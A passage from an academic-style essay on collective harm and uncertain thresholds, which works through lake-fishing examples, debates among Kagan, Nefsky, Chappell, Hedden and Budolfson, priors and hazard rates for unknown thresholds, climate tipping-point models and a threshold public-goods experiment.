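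In the announcement of a talk on such replies, Budolfson agrees that individual acts often have some important expected effect in realistic models, but adds that other acts of voting or buying have almost no effect in the same models. If consequentialism gives the wrong verdict in those cases, even hypothetical ones, he argues, the replies can't vindicate it as a general theory. Isaacs and colleagues make no such general claim. They limit their conclusion to people without detailed information about how their own purchase fits into the overall pattern.

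### Blocks of acts

The lake has one threshold and no market behind it, so no estimate like 0.76 is available. But the same distinction between one act and many applies. If N others overfish, k more fish crash the stock when the threshold T is one of the next k numbers. Their expected harm is

H × P(N + 1 ≤ T ≤ N + k).

The same rule applies in reverse when people hold back. If k of them each leave the one fish they would have caught, they save the stock when the threshold is one of the last k numbers the total would otherwise have reached.

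At the larger lake, each of 1,000 people can gain one extra fish, and a crash would lose the village 1,000 fish. Suppose everyone is overfishing, and a fisher's credence about the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 600 with a standard deviation of 100. The table shows what groups of different sizes can expect to save by leaving their extra fish.

| People who leave their fish | Chance that they save the stock | Expected saving | Saving per person |
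|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 750,000 | 0.0013 fish | 0.0013 fish |
| 100 | 0.13% | 1.3 fish | 0.013 fish |
| 200 | 2.3% | 23 fish | 0.11 fish |
| 300 | 16% | 159 fish | 0.53 fish |
| 400 | 50% | 500 fish | 1.25 fish |
| 500 | 84% | 841 fish | 1.7 fish |

One person who gives up a fish can expect to save about a thousandth of one, but 500 people who each give up one can expect to save 841 in total. The equal-efficacy premise fails because the first person to stop saves almost nothing, while the 400th, at the peak of the curve, saves about four fish.

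A village council that could bind 500 people to a catch limit would therefore have a strong reason to do so, although none of the 500 has much reason to stop alone. One person's acts over a lifetime are also a block, but usually a small one. Säde Hormio argues in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman 2024) that moral theories should look at patterns of behaviour over time and not at isolated acts. In this lake the change wouldn't help much, because a fisher who left ten extra fish would save less than a fiftieth of a fish in expectation.

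In 2020 Chappell argued that a distant threshold never makes the verdict about a group conflict with the verdict about its members. If the buffer before the threshold is too large to be used up by everyone who would change their behaviour if morality required it, the group can't expect to achieve anything, so neither the group nor the individual has a reason to act. If enough people would change, he says, nobody has grounds for being so confident that the buffer will hold. He accepts that a theory would fail by its own standards if people who all followed it correctly brought about a result they all abhorred, but he thinks arguments about buffers can't show that this happens to consequentialism.

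The first half of this holds for the lake. If only 100 people would ever consider stopping, they can expect to save 1.3 fish between them, and it makes sense for all of them to go on fishing. The second half needs more than a group of people willing to stop. Suppose all 1,000 would stop if morality required it, and each knows that the others are overfishing and will continue. Each works out that stopping alone would save a thousandth of a fish, so by act consequentialism nobody is required to stop, and nobody does. The stock almost certainly crashes, and the 1,000 fish they gained only make up for the 1,000 they lose. If about 430 people had overfished, the village would have gained 430 fish for an expected loss of about 45. Chappell says that when others are determined to do harm whatever I do, the fault lies with them, but here everyone is doing what act consequentialism requires, given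 what the others do.

His argument is stronger if the fishers are unsure about one another. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* he doubts that anyone can be confident about other people's consumption while social movements are urging them to change it. People who are themselves thinking of changing for moral reasons have particular reason to wonder how many others are doing the same. If our fisher thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that 399 others will also stop, her expected saving rises to about one fish, which is as much as she gives up. The argument therefore works only if many people are willing to act and also think it reasonably likely that the others will.

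Budolfson's own paper in the collection edited by Campbell and Torpman bears on this point, though it doesn't mention Chappell. In it, he argues against Parfit's claim that no plausible moral theory could be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson defines a theory as self-defeating in this way, roughly, when everyone can be certain that they will achieve its aims less well if they all do what it requires than if none of them do. Parfit thought that consequentialism avoided this defect because it gives everybody the same aims, so people who together achieve those aims as well as possible must have followed it.

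Budolfson replies with a case in which 1,000 people in isolation booths each choose between A and B. If everyone chooses A, each gets 99 units of good, and if everyone chooses B, each gets 100. Otherwise those who chose A get 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Everyone knows all this, and knows that everyone else will do what morality requires. Budolfson thinks that the danger of B is so obvious that each person can be sure the others will choose A. Each should then choose A as well, although they would all have been better off if everyone had chosen B. The threshold for that better result is 1,000 people choosing B, so a person who chooses it alone falls 999 short.

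Budolfson's conclusion depends on people being justified in expecting others to choose A. One could object that 1,000 perfectly moral people who knew this about one another would trust one another to choose B, and would then be acting as consequentialism requires. Budolfson grants that the best result is possible without anyone acting wrongly. But a theory has to guide people before they know what the others have chosen, and people in the booths cannot coordinate. The objection is weaker in the lake case, because the fishers can see that everyone else is already overfishing.

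Budolfson doesn't treat this as a failing specific to consequentialism. In a stampede, he says, anyone who stops is trampled and helps nobody, so every plausible moral theory tells each person to keep running even though it would be better if they all stopped. He infers that asking "what if everyone did that?" can't settle what one person should do about pollution. If individuals ought to cut their emissions, it must be for another reason, such as the harm those emissions do.

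## Nefsky's objection: harms with no sharp threshold

Every calculation so far has assumed that the threshold is a number the fisher doesn't know. Her chance of being pivotal depends on her credence that this number is exactly one more than the number of other people who overfish. If no number of extra fish divides a healthy stock from a ruined one, there are no possible thresholds for her to assign credence to, so the rule can't be used to calculate her chance of being pivotal.

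She might not know where the threshold lies, and she might think the lake could recover whatever the villagers do. A biologist could in principle settle both questions. But suppose the villagers together are certain to ruin the lake, and there is no first fish at which it counts as ruined. Then even a biologist who knew everything about the lake couldn't tell her where the threshold is, because there is no sharp threshold.

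Words such as "heap" and "bald" have blurred edges of this sort, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives them as standard examples of vague terms. They lead to an ancient puzzle. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness separates borderline questions that have an answer we can't reach from questions that are themselves incomplete, such as how few grains make a heap. Nefsky thinks that the question of where some collective harms begin may be incomplete in the same way.

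### A thousand switches

Kagan admits that his expected-value argument works only for triggering cases, and that some harms don't look like them. He imagines thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that nobody ever has more than one particle from any one factory in view. Together the factories turn the sky grey, but nobody's view would change if one factory stopped. If so, each owner has no chance of making the view worse, and since the factory presumably does some good, running it has a positive expected value.

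Kagan's main example adapts a case of Parfit's. A machine gives a victim electric shocks, and a thousand people each control one switch. With no switches on, the victim feels nothing, and with all of them on he is in agony. But each switch adds so little current that he can never tell whether one more or one fewer is on. Some people reply that each switch harms him imperceptibly. Kagan allows that there may be imperceptible harms of other kinds, but he finds it hard to make sense of an imperceptible increase in pain, since pain matters because of how it feels.

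So he tries to prove that the case is impossible. Let state 0 be the state with no switches on, state 1 the state with one switch on, and so on. If we ask the victim in state 0 whether he is in pain, he says no. State 1 feels the same to him, so he must say no there too. If every state feels the same as the one before it, he must still say no in state 1,000. But in that state he is in agony and would certainly say yes, so at least one state must feel different from the one before it.

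Kagan allows that the change at that point may be much smaller than a jump from comfort to pain. The victim's confident "no" may become a hesitant one, or he may report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He may notice the difference only by comparing each state with a third, not by comparing the two directly. For example, state 66 might feel just like state 0, while state 67 does not. Kagan concludes that every collective harm of the troubling kind is a triggering case, and that expected-value reasoning can handle it.

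### What the proof leaves out

Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). According to Hedden, one of her objections is that Kagan simply dismisses the sorites paradox, since his proof has the same form as the argument about the heap. Kagan had anticipated this objection. He says that his proof doesn't solve the paradox, because the paradox needs only the claim that one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, and that claim can be true even if the grain makes a perceptible difference.

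Her objection about the reports is harder to answer. What the victim says can change without a change in what he feels. Extra current might affect his nerves or tissue and make him slightly more likely to say "ouch" although the pain is the same. Even if the two states feel different, the second need not feel worse.

The second gap affects the expected-harm calculation. Suppose we know only that the victim starts to hesitate at some state. Someone who is equally likely to be at any step then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a moment's hesitation, and the expected harm of that is far less than a thousandth of the agony. For the expected harm to be a proportionate share, the felt steps together must contain all of the harm. Kagan's proof shows only that there is at least one felt step, though he thinks there will be many.

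Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, defends Kagan's conclusion that there is always a threshold but finds a different fault in the argument. He considers three leading theories of vagueness. On the epistemic view, vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. Three-valued logic allows statements about borderline cases to be neither true nor false. Supervaluationism counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. Each way draws the line somewhere, so "there is a threshold" is true even though no particular number is the threshold. Gunnemyr argues that all three imply a threshold in every collective harm case, but none implies that anyone could perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumes about pain, crossing the threshold might do no harm that counts.

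He also examines two ways to repair the proof. One assumes that a person who can't tell A from B or B from C also can't tell A from C, which is controversial. The other assumes that the victim can always find a third state that reveals the difference, but such a state may not exist.

### When the boundary is blurred but the harm is graded

Nefsky also applies her objection to Kagan's own lake example. Perhaps no particular fish causes the crash, she suggests, because there is no sharp line between a population that can replenish itself and one that cannot. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, replies that only our description of the population is vague, since the number of offspring the fish have is determinate. Near the vague boundary, each fish taken, or every few fish, makes the stock a little less able to recover, and at some point we stop calling it healthy. He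 thinks nothing that fundamentally matters is vague, because what matters morally is in the world and vagueness is only in our descriptions of it.

Suppose that in the village of sixty fishers, where a crash means losing 6,000 fish, 35 extra fish clearly leave the stock healthy and 45 clearly ruin it. Someone could then reasonably draw the line at any of the ten numbers from 36 to 45. The table shows how this vagueness affects the expected loss from one fisher's extra fish, first when she knows that exactly 40 others will overfish, and then when she thinks any number of others from 30 to 49 is equally likely.

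| What the blurred boundary amounts to | Exactly 40 others | 30 to 49 others |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp threshold, equally likely to be any of the ten numbers | 600 fish | 300 fish |
| Graded harm, with 600 fish lost at each of the ten steps | 600 fish | 300 fish |
| Ten acceptable places to draw the line, none of them the correct one | 6,000 fish for one place, none for the other nine | 300 fish for all ten |

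The first two rows always agree, because a graded harm gives the same expected loss as a sharp threshold would if the credence in each number equalled the share of the harm done at that step. So if Chappell is right, the fisher can keep the ordinary rule, but its limits still apply. For example, if she knew that only 20 others would overfish, every row would be zero, because she would be far below the whole blurred region. The two rows differ in what she could learn. With a sharp threshold, a perfect study of the lake would change her expected loss from 600 fish to either 6,000 or zero, whereas a graded loss of 600 would stay the same.

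The third row shows what supervaluationism suggests, a family of sharp thresholds instead of one. She can't average over the ten numbers as though one were correct. In a footnote, Hedden proposes that consequentialists should forbid an act if some alternative has a higher expected value on every acceptable way of settling what is indeterminate. In the first column, his proposal doesn't forbid taking the extra fish, since she comes out one fish ahead on nine of the ten ways. In the second column, it forbids taking it, because she would lose the village 300 fish on all ten. Her uncertainty about the others covers the whole blurred region, so the result is the same wherever in that region the threshold is placed.

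Chappell's reading is convincing for the lake because later catches can be counted. Even if the word "ruined" is vague, each number of extra fish leads to a definite loss. The losses from the sixty steps between nobody overfishing and everybody overfishing must add up to 6,000, so they cannot all be zero.

Fairness is a harder case for Chappell. Nefsky imagines a committee dividing a large supply of clean water between two poor communities with equal claims to it. A fair division is a roughly equal one, and a few drops either way don't make it less fair. One reader of Chappell's post used this example to argue that only rough equality matters, not exact equality in the number of molecules. Chappell admitted that it was a more compelling case. He suggested that each drop away from perfect equality might make the division very slightly less fair, or that there might be a sharp moral line that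 we can't know. He doesn't claim to have refuted the alternative, and it is hard to see how facts about water could refute it.

Chappell's case is stronger for a machine that Nefsky describes, which registers voltage only in whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage a nanovolt at a time until it is within the machine's margin of error, and at some moment the reading changes from 0 to 1. That moment probably depends on some disturbance in the machine or the room, so Nefsky thinks we can't say that the reading would have stayed at 0 without the last nanovolt. Chappell replies that, given the disturbance, there was still some lowest voltage that would have been enough. If the last nanovolt wasn't needed, the reading depended on the voltage passing some earlier level. The mistake resembles the one about the 50th customer at the butcher's counter, whose place in the queue didn't show whether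 her purchase mattered.

A margin of error also doesn't reduce the expected effect. Suppose the machine takes one reading and may be wrong by up to 1 percent either way, with every error in that range equally likely. The range covers 20 billion nanovolts, so each extra nanovolt within it raises the chance of a reading of 1 by 1 in 20 billion. Random error makes a sharp threshold behave like a gradual slope, and the increases in probability along the slope still add up to one.

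### Exactly as painful

Pain can't be counted as fish can, so Hedden looks for a reason some switch must matter that doesn't rely on what the victim reports. He argues that "exactly as painful as" is transitive. If each state were exactly as painful as the next, state 0 would be exactly as painful as state 1,000, which is false. So at least one state is not exactly as painful as the next. He thinks every relation of the form "exactly as … as" is transitive, including "exactly as fair as" and "exactly as good as".

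Hedden thinks people find the torture case puzzling because they confuse being unable to tell two states apart, which is not a transitive relation, with the states being equally painful. Two states may differ slightly in how painful they are even if the victim can't tell which is worse, especially when relying on memory and in severe pain. Similarly, two things may differ in temperature even if a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Against the view that only noticeable differences matter, Hedden asks us to imagine an animal that feels pain but can't compare its own states. No two states would be noticeably different to it, but agony would still be worse for it than a mild ache.

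This seems right, but on Hedden's account pain can get worse without the victim being able to perceive it in any way, which Kagan denied.

If a switcher is unsure enough about how many others will flip their switches, we can show that her act carries a proportionate share of the expected harm without finding any particular step that matters. Suppose she thinks any number of others from 0 to 999 is equally likely to flip their switches. If she doesn't flip hers, states 0 to 999 each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If she does, states 1 to 1,000 each have that chance. States 1 to 999 are equally likely either way, so flipping her switch replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no pain with a 1 in 1,000 chance of agony. The expected harm of her act is a thousandth of the difference between no pain and agony, whether the pain rises in one jump, in many small steps or with no sharp boundary anywhere.

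She doesn't need to be that ignorant. If she knows that between 700 and 799 others will flip their switches, and thinks each number equally likely, her act replaces a 1 in 100 chance of state 700 with a 1 in 100 chance of state 800. This counts against flipping as long as state 800 is worse than state 700, however the states in between compare. If she can narrow the number down to two or three, she has to compare states that are almost the same, and the doubts about neighbouring states return.

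### When no step is worse

Hedden's argument shows that some state is not exactly as good as the one before it, but this doesn't imply that any state is worse. Two things may have value parity, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. His example is a choice between a job in philosophy and one in journalism. Neither seems better, and adding $100 to the philosophy salary doesn't make that job better. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made the philosophy job better.

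Hedden changes the torture machine so that each state is on a par with the one before it. Each switch makes the pain one point more intense and changes it from throbbing to burning or back. State 0 is throbbing pain of intensity 1, state 1 is burning pain of intensity 2, state 2 is throbbing pain of intensity 3, and so on. Burning pain is on a par with throbbing pain one point more or less intense, so no state is worse than the one before it, although the last is far worse than the first. Hedden suspects that climate change may be partly like this, because a small increase in emissions makes some people worse off and others better off, and may even change who is born.

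Each person can now be certain that flipping her switch won't make the outcome worse. On a principle of the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield's, someone who is certain that neither option will bring about greater value may choose either, so she may flip it. Hedden turns to a rival rule, Prospectism, which he takes from Caspar Hare. Under this rule, we consider every way of assigning definite values to the outcomes that fits the comparisons we do have, and an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one such assignment. If any number of other flippers from 0 to 999 is equally likely, flipping replaces a 1-in-1,000 chance of state 0 with the same chance of state 1,000. State 0 is better on every assignment, so the rule forbids flipping.

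If she knows exactly how many others will flip their switches, the rule permits it. Hedden says that the cases in between depend on the details, and a simple version shows how. Suppose that reasonable people may rate burning pain as anything from 1.5 points milder to 1.5 points worse than throbbing pain of the same intensity, and call this difference c. If an even number of others flip, her switch turns throbbing pain into burning pain one point more intense, which is worse by 1 + c. If an odd number flip, it is worse by 1 − c. Either figure can be negative, so she can't be sure that her switch makes things worse. But if p is her credence that the number is even, the expected worsening is

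1 + c × (2p − 1).

This is positive for every value of c in the range as long as p lies between one sixth and five sixths. She only needs to be reasonably unsure whether the number of others is odd or even, a much weaker condition than thinking every number from 0 to 999 equally likely.

Hedden's conclusion is conditional on Prospectism, and he concedes that it is odd to forbid an act that we know won't make anything worse. But he thinks the rival theories have serious problems too.

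### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky has another objection that would apply even if every threshold were sharp. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she compares two people. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, often flies away for the weekend, and takes her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, almost always walks, cycles or takes public transport, and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods for a hike. Nefsky thinks a good account should find fault with Lavish and not with Green, and she argues that an expected-value account can't do both.

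The expected-value argument may not even show that Lavish does anything wrong. If her drive takes emissions across some threshold, somebody else's would have crossed it a fraction of a second later. The philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny difference in timing could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the difference is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. She allows one real chance of doing harm. Global emissions may peak some day, and if the peak falls exactly on a threshold, each drive will have made a difference.

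She calls this coincidence highly unlikely, but it is what being pivotal means. Nobody can predict the peak to within one car journey, and if there are many thresholds close together, the reasoning about the butcher's counter implies that each drive carries about its proportionate share of the expected harm. A drive therefore seems more likely to have appreciable expected harm than she suggests, though this depends on how the harms of warming are distributed.

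Broome also points to gradual harms, such as sinking water tables and rising seas, to which each act may add an imperceptible amount. Nefsky replies that raising the sea by a trillionth of a metre may do no additional harm. That may be true of most such rises, but a trillion of them make a metre, so if a one-metre rise does great harm, at least one of them must do some harm.

Suppose Lavish's Sunday drive has enough expected harm to be wrong. Nefsky stipulates that one of Green's trips to the woods produces the same emissions and gives her the same pleasure. The two trips have the same expected value, so Green acts wrongly too, which Nefsky finds implausible given how little Green emits overall. Evaluating whole lifestyles doesn't avoid the problem. On the usual theory, the expected harm of a year of Sunday drives comes from the individual drives, so the year can't be wrong unless at least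 some of the drives are. The chance of harm per litre of petrol hardly changes over the amount one person burns, so the fiftieth drive is about as bad as the first.

Nefsky concludes that the obligation should be what she calls an imperfect one, to avoid emitting too much over time. Lavish violates it and Green doesn't, although neither has a special excuse for any one trip. She grants that this won't persuade someone who already accepts expected value as a general theory of what to do. They can say that Green's hike is a small wrong and that Lavish commits dozens. The dilemma is evidence against using expected harm as the only test of whether an act is permissible, but it gives no reason to doubt that the expected harm of a drive is proportionate.

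It also leaves open why anyone has a reason to cut emissions if doing so makes no difference. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky answers that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. Roughly, giving a pint to the thirsty men can help if they might still go without relief partly because too few people give. This condition doesn't require a sharp threshold or a chance of being pivotal. It would give a fisher a reason to leave her extra fish as long as it is still open whether enough others will do the same.

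Asker (2023), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that helping does not solve the problem. Nefsky asks those who appeal to participation why taking part should matter if the victim suffers the same either way, and someone could ask her the same about help. The condition for helping also doesn't determine how much help is worth. A fisher whose extra fish loses the village thirty in expectation can compare that loss with the one fish she gains, but if she knows only that restraint would help, she can't tell whether it is worth one fish or fifty.

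In the case of the thirsty men, the two approaches often lead to the same act. Ten thousand people each have a pint to share among ten thousand men, so one pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint. Suppose a giver thinks any number of others from 0 to 9,999 is equally likely to give. The expected benefit of her pint is then one ten-thousandth of the benefit of everyone getting a full pint rather than nothing, which equals the benefit of a full pint for one man. If she knows that exactly 6,000 others will give, the value of her pint depends on how much one more drop helps men who have already had more than half a pint, and Nefsky and her critics disagree about that.

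## Choosing a distribution for a threshold that has not been crossed

The fisher's expected harm can be several times her share or almost nothing, depending on the probability distribution over where the threshold lies. That distribution is given in the lake stories, but nobody supplies one for a real threshold. Suppose the extra catch has reached 100 fish without a crash, a crash would be visible at once, and a biologist is sure that 1,000 extra fish would cause one. Even if nobody knows anything more, a fisher considering the next fish has to spread her credence over thresholds from 101 to 1,000.

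### Equal credence in what?

The principle of indifference does not give her a single distribution, because she has no evidence about either the threshold's exact value or its order of magnitude. If she treats every number as equally likely, each gets a probability of 1/900, so the threshold has an 11 percent chance of being between 100 and 200 and a 44 percent chance of being between 400 and 800. She could just as well be indifferent on the scale of orders of magnitude and use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each tenfold range and therefore to each doubling. Both ranges then get about 30 percent.

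An even spread stays even if she counts the catch in dozens, but not if she switches to a scale that is a curved function of the first. People often have two such scales to choose from. In DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the world economy and climate, the planet eventually warms by 3°C each time the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles (Lemoine and Traeger 2012, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*). The concentration before industrialisation was about 280 parts per million, so two doublings take it to 1,120 and bring 6°C of warming. Two people who can both claim to have no evidence for one climate threshold over another may then disagree about the chance that it lies below 560 parts per million. Someone who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature up to 6°C puts that chance at 1 in 2, while someone who thinks it is equally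 likely to be at any concentration from 280 to 1,120 puts it at 1 in 3.

So we can apply the principle only after choosing a scale, and choosing one takes some knowledge. Knowing how the harm comes about is sometimes enough. If the biologist has counted the fish and thinks the stock crashes when some unknown fraction of them is gone, an even spread over the number of fish makes sense. If nobody knows whether the lake holds a thousand fish or a million, the uncertainty is about orders of magnitude, and the logarithmic scale fits better.

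### The hazard rate

If the others stop at 100 extra fish, the fisher needs the chance that the threshold is 101, given that it is above 100. This is the hazard rate, the chance that the next unit crosses the threshold, given that no earlier unit has. If f(x) is the probability density of the threshold at level x, and F(x) the probability that the threshold is no higher than x, then

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

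Dividing by the prior probability that the threshold is above 100 accounts for the fact that it has not been crossed. This moves the credence that was on numbers up to 100 to the higher numbers, in proportion to the credence they already had.

For a uniform distribution from 0 to 1,000, the density is 1/1,000 and the probability that the threshold lies above 100 is 0.9, so

h(100) = 0.001 / 0.9 = 0.0011.

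A log-uniform distribution needs a lower limit above zero, which we can call a. Its density is 1/(x × ln(1,000/a)), and the probability that the threshold lies above x is ln(1,000/x)/ln(1,000/a). When we divide, the lower limit cancels out:

h(100) = 1 / (100 × ln(1,000/100)) = 1/230 = 0.0043.

For an exponential distribution with a mean of 500, the density is e^(−x/500)/500 and the probability above x is e^(−x/500), so the hazard rate is 1/500, or 0.002, at every level. This suits someone who thinks each further fish is exactly as dangerous as the last. It also conflicts with the biologist's view, because it has no upper limit and leaves about a 1 in 7 chance that 1,000 extra fish would not crash the stock.

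| Distribution | Chance that the next fish crosses the threshold | Chance that one of the next 100 does | Chance that her fish is pivotal if the others go on to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to 1,000 | 0.0011 | 11% | 0.0011 |
| Log-uniform up to 1,000 | 0.0043 | 30% | 0.0009 |
| Exponential, mean 500 | 0.0020 | 18% | 0.0009 |

Under the uniform distribution, the expected harm from the next fish is exactly an equal share of the harm of a crash, divided among the 900 fish still to come. It is 1.8 times that share under the exponential distribution and nearly four times under the log-uniform.

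The hazard rate at the present level is the right figure only for someone whose act adds to a total that would otherwise stay there. A fisher who expects the others to take 400 more fish this season needs the probability that the threshold is 501, even if she goes out first. For her, the log-uniform distribution gives the lowest of the three figures instead of the highest, because it puts so much credence on thresholds just above 100 that little remains for those around 500.

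The choice of distribution also determines how a safe record affects the risk of the next step. With a uniform distribution, the hazard rate rises from 0.0011 at 100 to 0.002 at 500 and 0.01 at 900, because the same total credence covers a shrinking range. With an exponential distribution, the rate stays constant. With a log-uniform distribution, it falls to 0.0027 at a level of about 370, then rises steeply.

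### A climate threshold in an economic model

Lemoine and Traeger used a uniform distribution to work out how much an unknown climate threshold should change policy. They started with DICE, a climate-economy model in which a planner weighs present consumption against the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They added a tipping point, an irreversible change in the climate system that occurs when warming crosses an unknown temperature. They modelled two kinds. One makes the climate more sensitive, so that doubling the carbon dioxide concentration warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. The other slows the movement of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75 percent.

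Every temperature between the highest one reached so far and 4.27°C has the same chance of being the threshold. They picked this upper limit so that the expected threshold, as of 2005, was 2.5°C. The planner finds out at once whether a new temperature has set off the change, and if it hasn't, she rules out every threshold up to that temperature. When warming goes from T to a higher level T′, the chance of crossing is therefore

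(T′ − T) / (4.27 − T).

A tenth of a degree carries a 3 percent risk when warming stands at 1°C and an 8 percent risk at 3°C.

Without a tipping point, the best carbon tax for 2015 in this model is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The strongest increase in climate sensitivity raises it to $13.50, and the strongest weakening of carbon sinks raises it to $14. Peak warming falls from 3.3°C to 2.8°C with the more sensitive climate and to 3.0°C with the weaker sinks. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, again reported a reduction of up to half a degree, and found that tipping points raise the best tax by more over time. All of these figures assume that the world never crosses the threshold, so the changes in tax and warming reflect only the risk of crossing it.

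The answer depends a good deal on the upper limit. If it is 3°C, the 2015 tax rises as high as $16.50 and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As the limit rises towards 9°C, the best policy approaches the one for a world without tipping points. This is partly because each degree then carries less risk, and partly because more of the credence goes to thresholds that the world would never reach. Even a planner who ignores tipping points stops warming at 3.33°C, so a threshold above that has no effect. If warming was 0.73°C in 2005, as the paper's averages imply, the base case gives 27 percent of the credence to such thresholds, and a limit of 9°C gives them 69 percent.

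Lemoine and Traeger call threshold distributions "guesstimates". They also modelled a planner who dislikes unreliable probabilities more than ordinary risks, but even an extreme dislike changed the near-term tax by less than $2 per tonne, a smaller effect than the upper limit had.

### When survival is weak evidence

A planner who learns immediately that the current level of warming is safe can safely stop there. In a version of Lemoine and Traeger's model where temperature responds immediately to emissions, the planner spends most of the next century at the highest level of warming known to be safe. In the real climate, though, a crossing may take decades to show. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the point at which its melting speeds up. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model a planner who sees the catastrophe when it happens but never sees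 what triggered it. They call the probability that the catastrophe has already been triggered, given that it has not yet happened, the "legacy of the past."

We can add such a delay to the lake. Suppose that a crash comes ten years after the crossing on average, with the same chance each year, and that the catch jumped straight to 100. Under a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000, there was a two-thirds chance beforehand that the threshold was 100 or lower.

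| Years since the catch reached 100 | Chance that the threshold is already behind | Chance that the next fish crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 42% | 0.0025 |
| 30 | 9% | 0.0039 |
| Crossing shows at once | 0 | 0.0043 |

After one quiet year, the fisher knows hardly more than she did at the start. The next fish is less likely to do the damage than the hazard rate suggests, but only because the threshold may already have been crossed. The lower limit of the distribution, which cancelled out before, now matters because it affects how much credence she initially placed below 100. If she had started with a uniform distribution, the chance that the threshold had already been crossed would be 9 percent after one year, and the delay would hardly affect her estimate for the next fish.

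The timing of past steps therefore matters as well as their size. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two histories that reach the same level. If the level rose early and then held steady, a crossing would probably have shown by now, so survival is good evidence that none has occurred. If it rose sharply only recently, survival "conveys almost no information", and beliefs should change little.

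A moving threshold also weakens the evidence. If the lake's threshold varies with the weather, not crossing it in a wet year with 100 extra fish doesn't rule out a threshold of 80 in a dry year. It only makes such low thresholds somewhat less likely in general.

In Liski and Salanié's model, how a planner should respond to the possibility that she has already crossed the threshold depends on whether she can still limit the damage. If the loss will be about the same whatever she does now, a higher chance that a collapse is coming makes her less cautious, since she may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. If the loss grows steeply with the level at the moment of collapse, she cuts back sharply at first, then lets the level rise again as years pass without a collapse and the danger from the past fades. Their proofs assume that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises. This is true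 of uniform and exponential distributions but not of log-uniform ones, so someone who is unsure about orders of magnitude can't apply their results directly.

Other economists avoid thresholds and make the yearly chance of catastrophe depend only on the current level. In such a model, holding the level constant never makes the planner safe, and she learns nothing from surviving. In *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, an earlier version of their work, Liski and Salanié (2019) observed that a climate model of this kind by Thomas Lontzek and colleagues leads to very different policy advice from Lemoine and Traeger's. They caution that the two models differ in several ways. One important difference is that Lemoine and Traeger's model puts an upper limit on the threshold, so the hazard rate rises without bound as the level approaches that limit, whereas the rate stays bounded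 in the model by Lontzek and colleagues.

### Paying to avoid a loss

Economists have also tested how people behave when they are told the distribution. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group's chips fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, then bought as many as they liked. Each group played once for real money.

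In some groups, the threshold was certain to be 150 chips. In the others, a computerised wheel picked it after the purchases, with every number in a range centred on 150 equally likely. In every version, a group would have done best by buying enough chips to be completely safe. Even with the widest range, which required buying all 200 chips, this would have left each member with €10, compared with a loss of €4 if nobody bought any.

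The formula for a single threshold predicts how much a student gains from buying one more chip. If the group's total lies within a range W chips wide, each additional chip has about a 1/W chance of preventing the loss, so it is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to the student.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer, within the range | Average number of chips per group | Groups of ten that reached safety for certain |
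|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 150.9 | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 |

An expensive chip pays for itself when the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse beyond that width, and it did. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, no group had any chance, since the most any group bought was 139 chips. With the widest range, one group bought 107 chips and so had a 7 percent chance. Students also broke their pledges more often with the widest range, where only 18 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 98 percent when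 the threshold was known.

A wide range of possible thresholds makes any one chip less likely to be pivotal, which discourages people from buying the expensive ones. The total then falls below the range, where one more chip cannot prevent the loss. In nearly all the groups with the three widest ranges, a student who bought one extra chip to help the others would have gained them only €0.05 each.

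The prediction assumes that students care only about their own money. Someone who counted the losses of all ten students would value a chip at 150/W + 0.50 euros. Even with the widest range this is €2, so the chip would still be worth its price. A consequentialist in these groups therefore had reason to buy if she expected the total to lie within the range, but no reason to buy an expensive chip if she expected the total to stop at 77.

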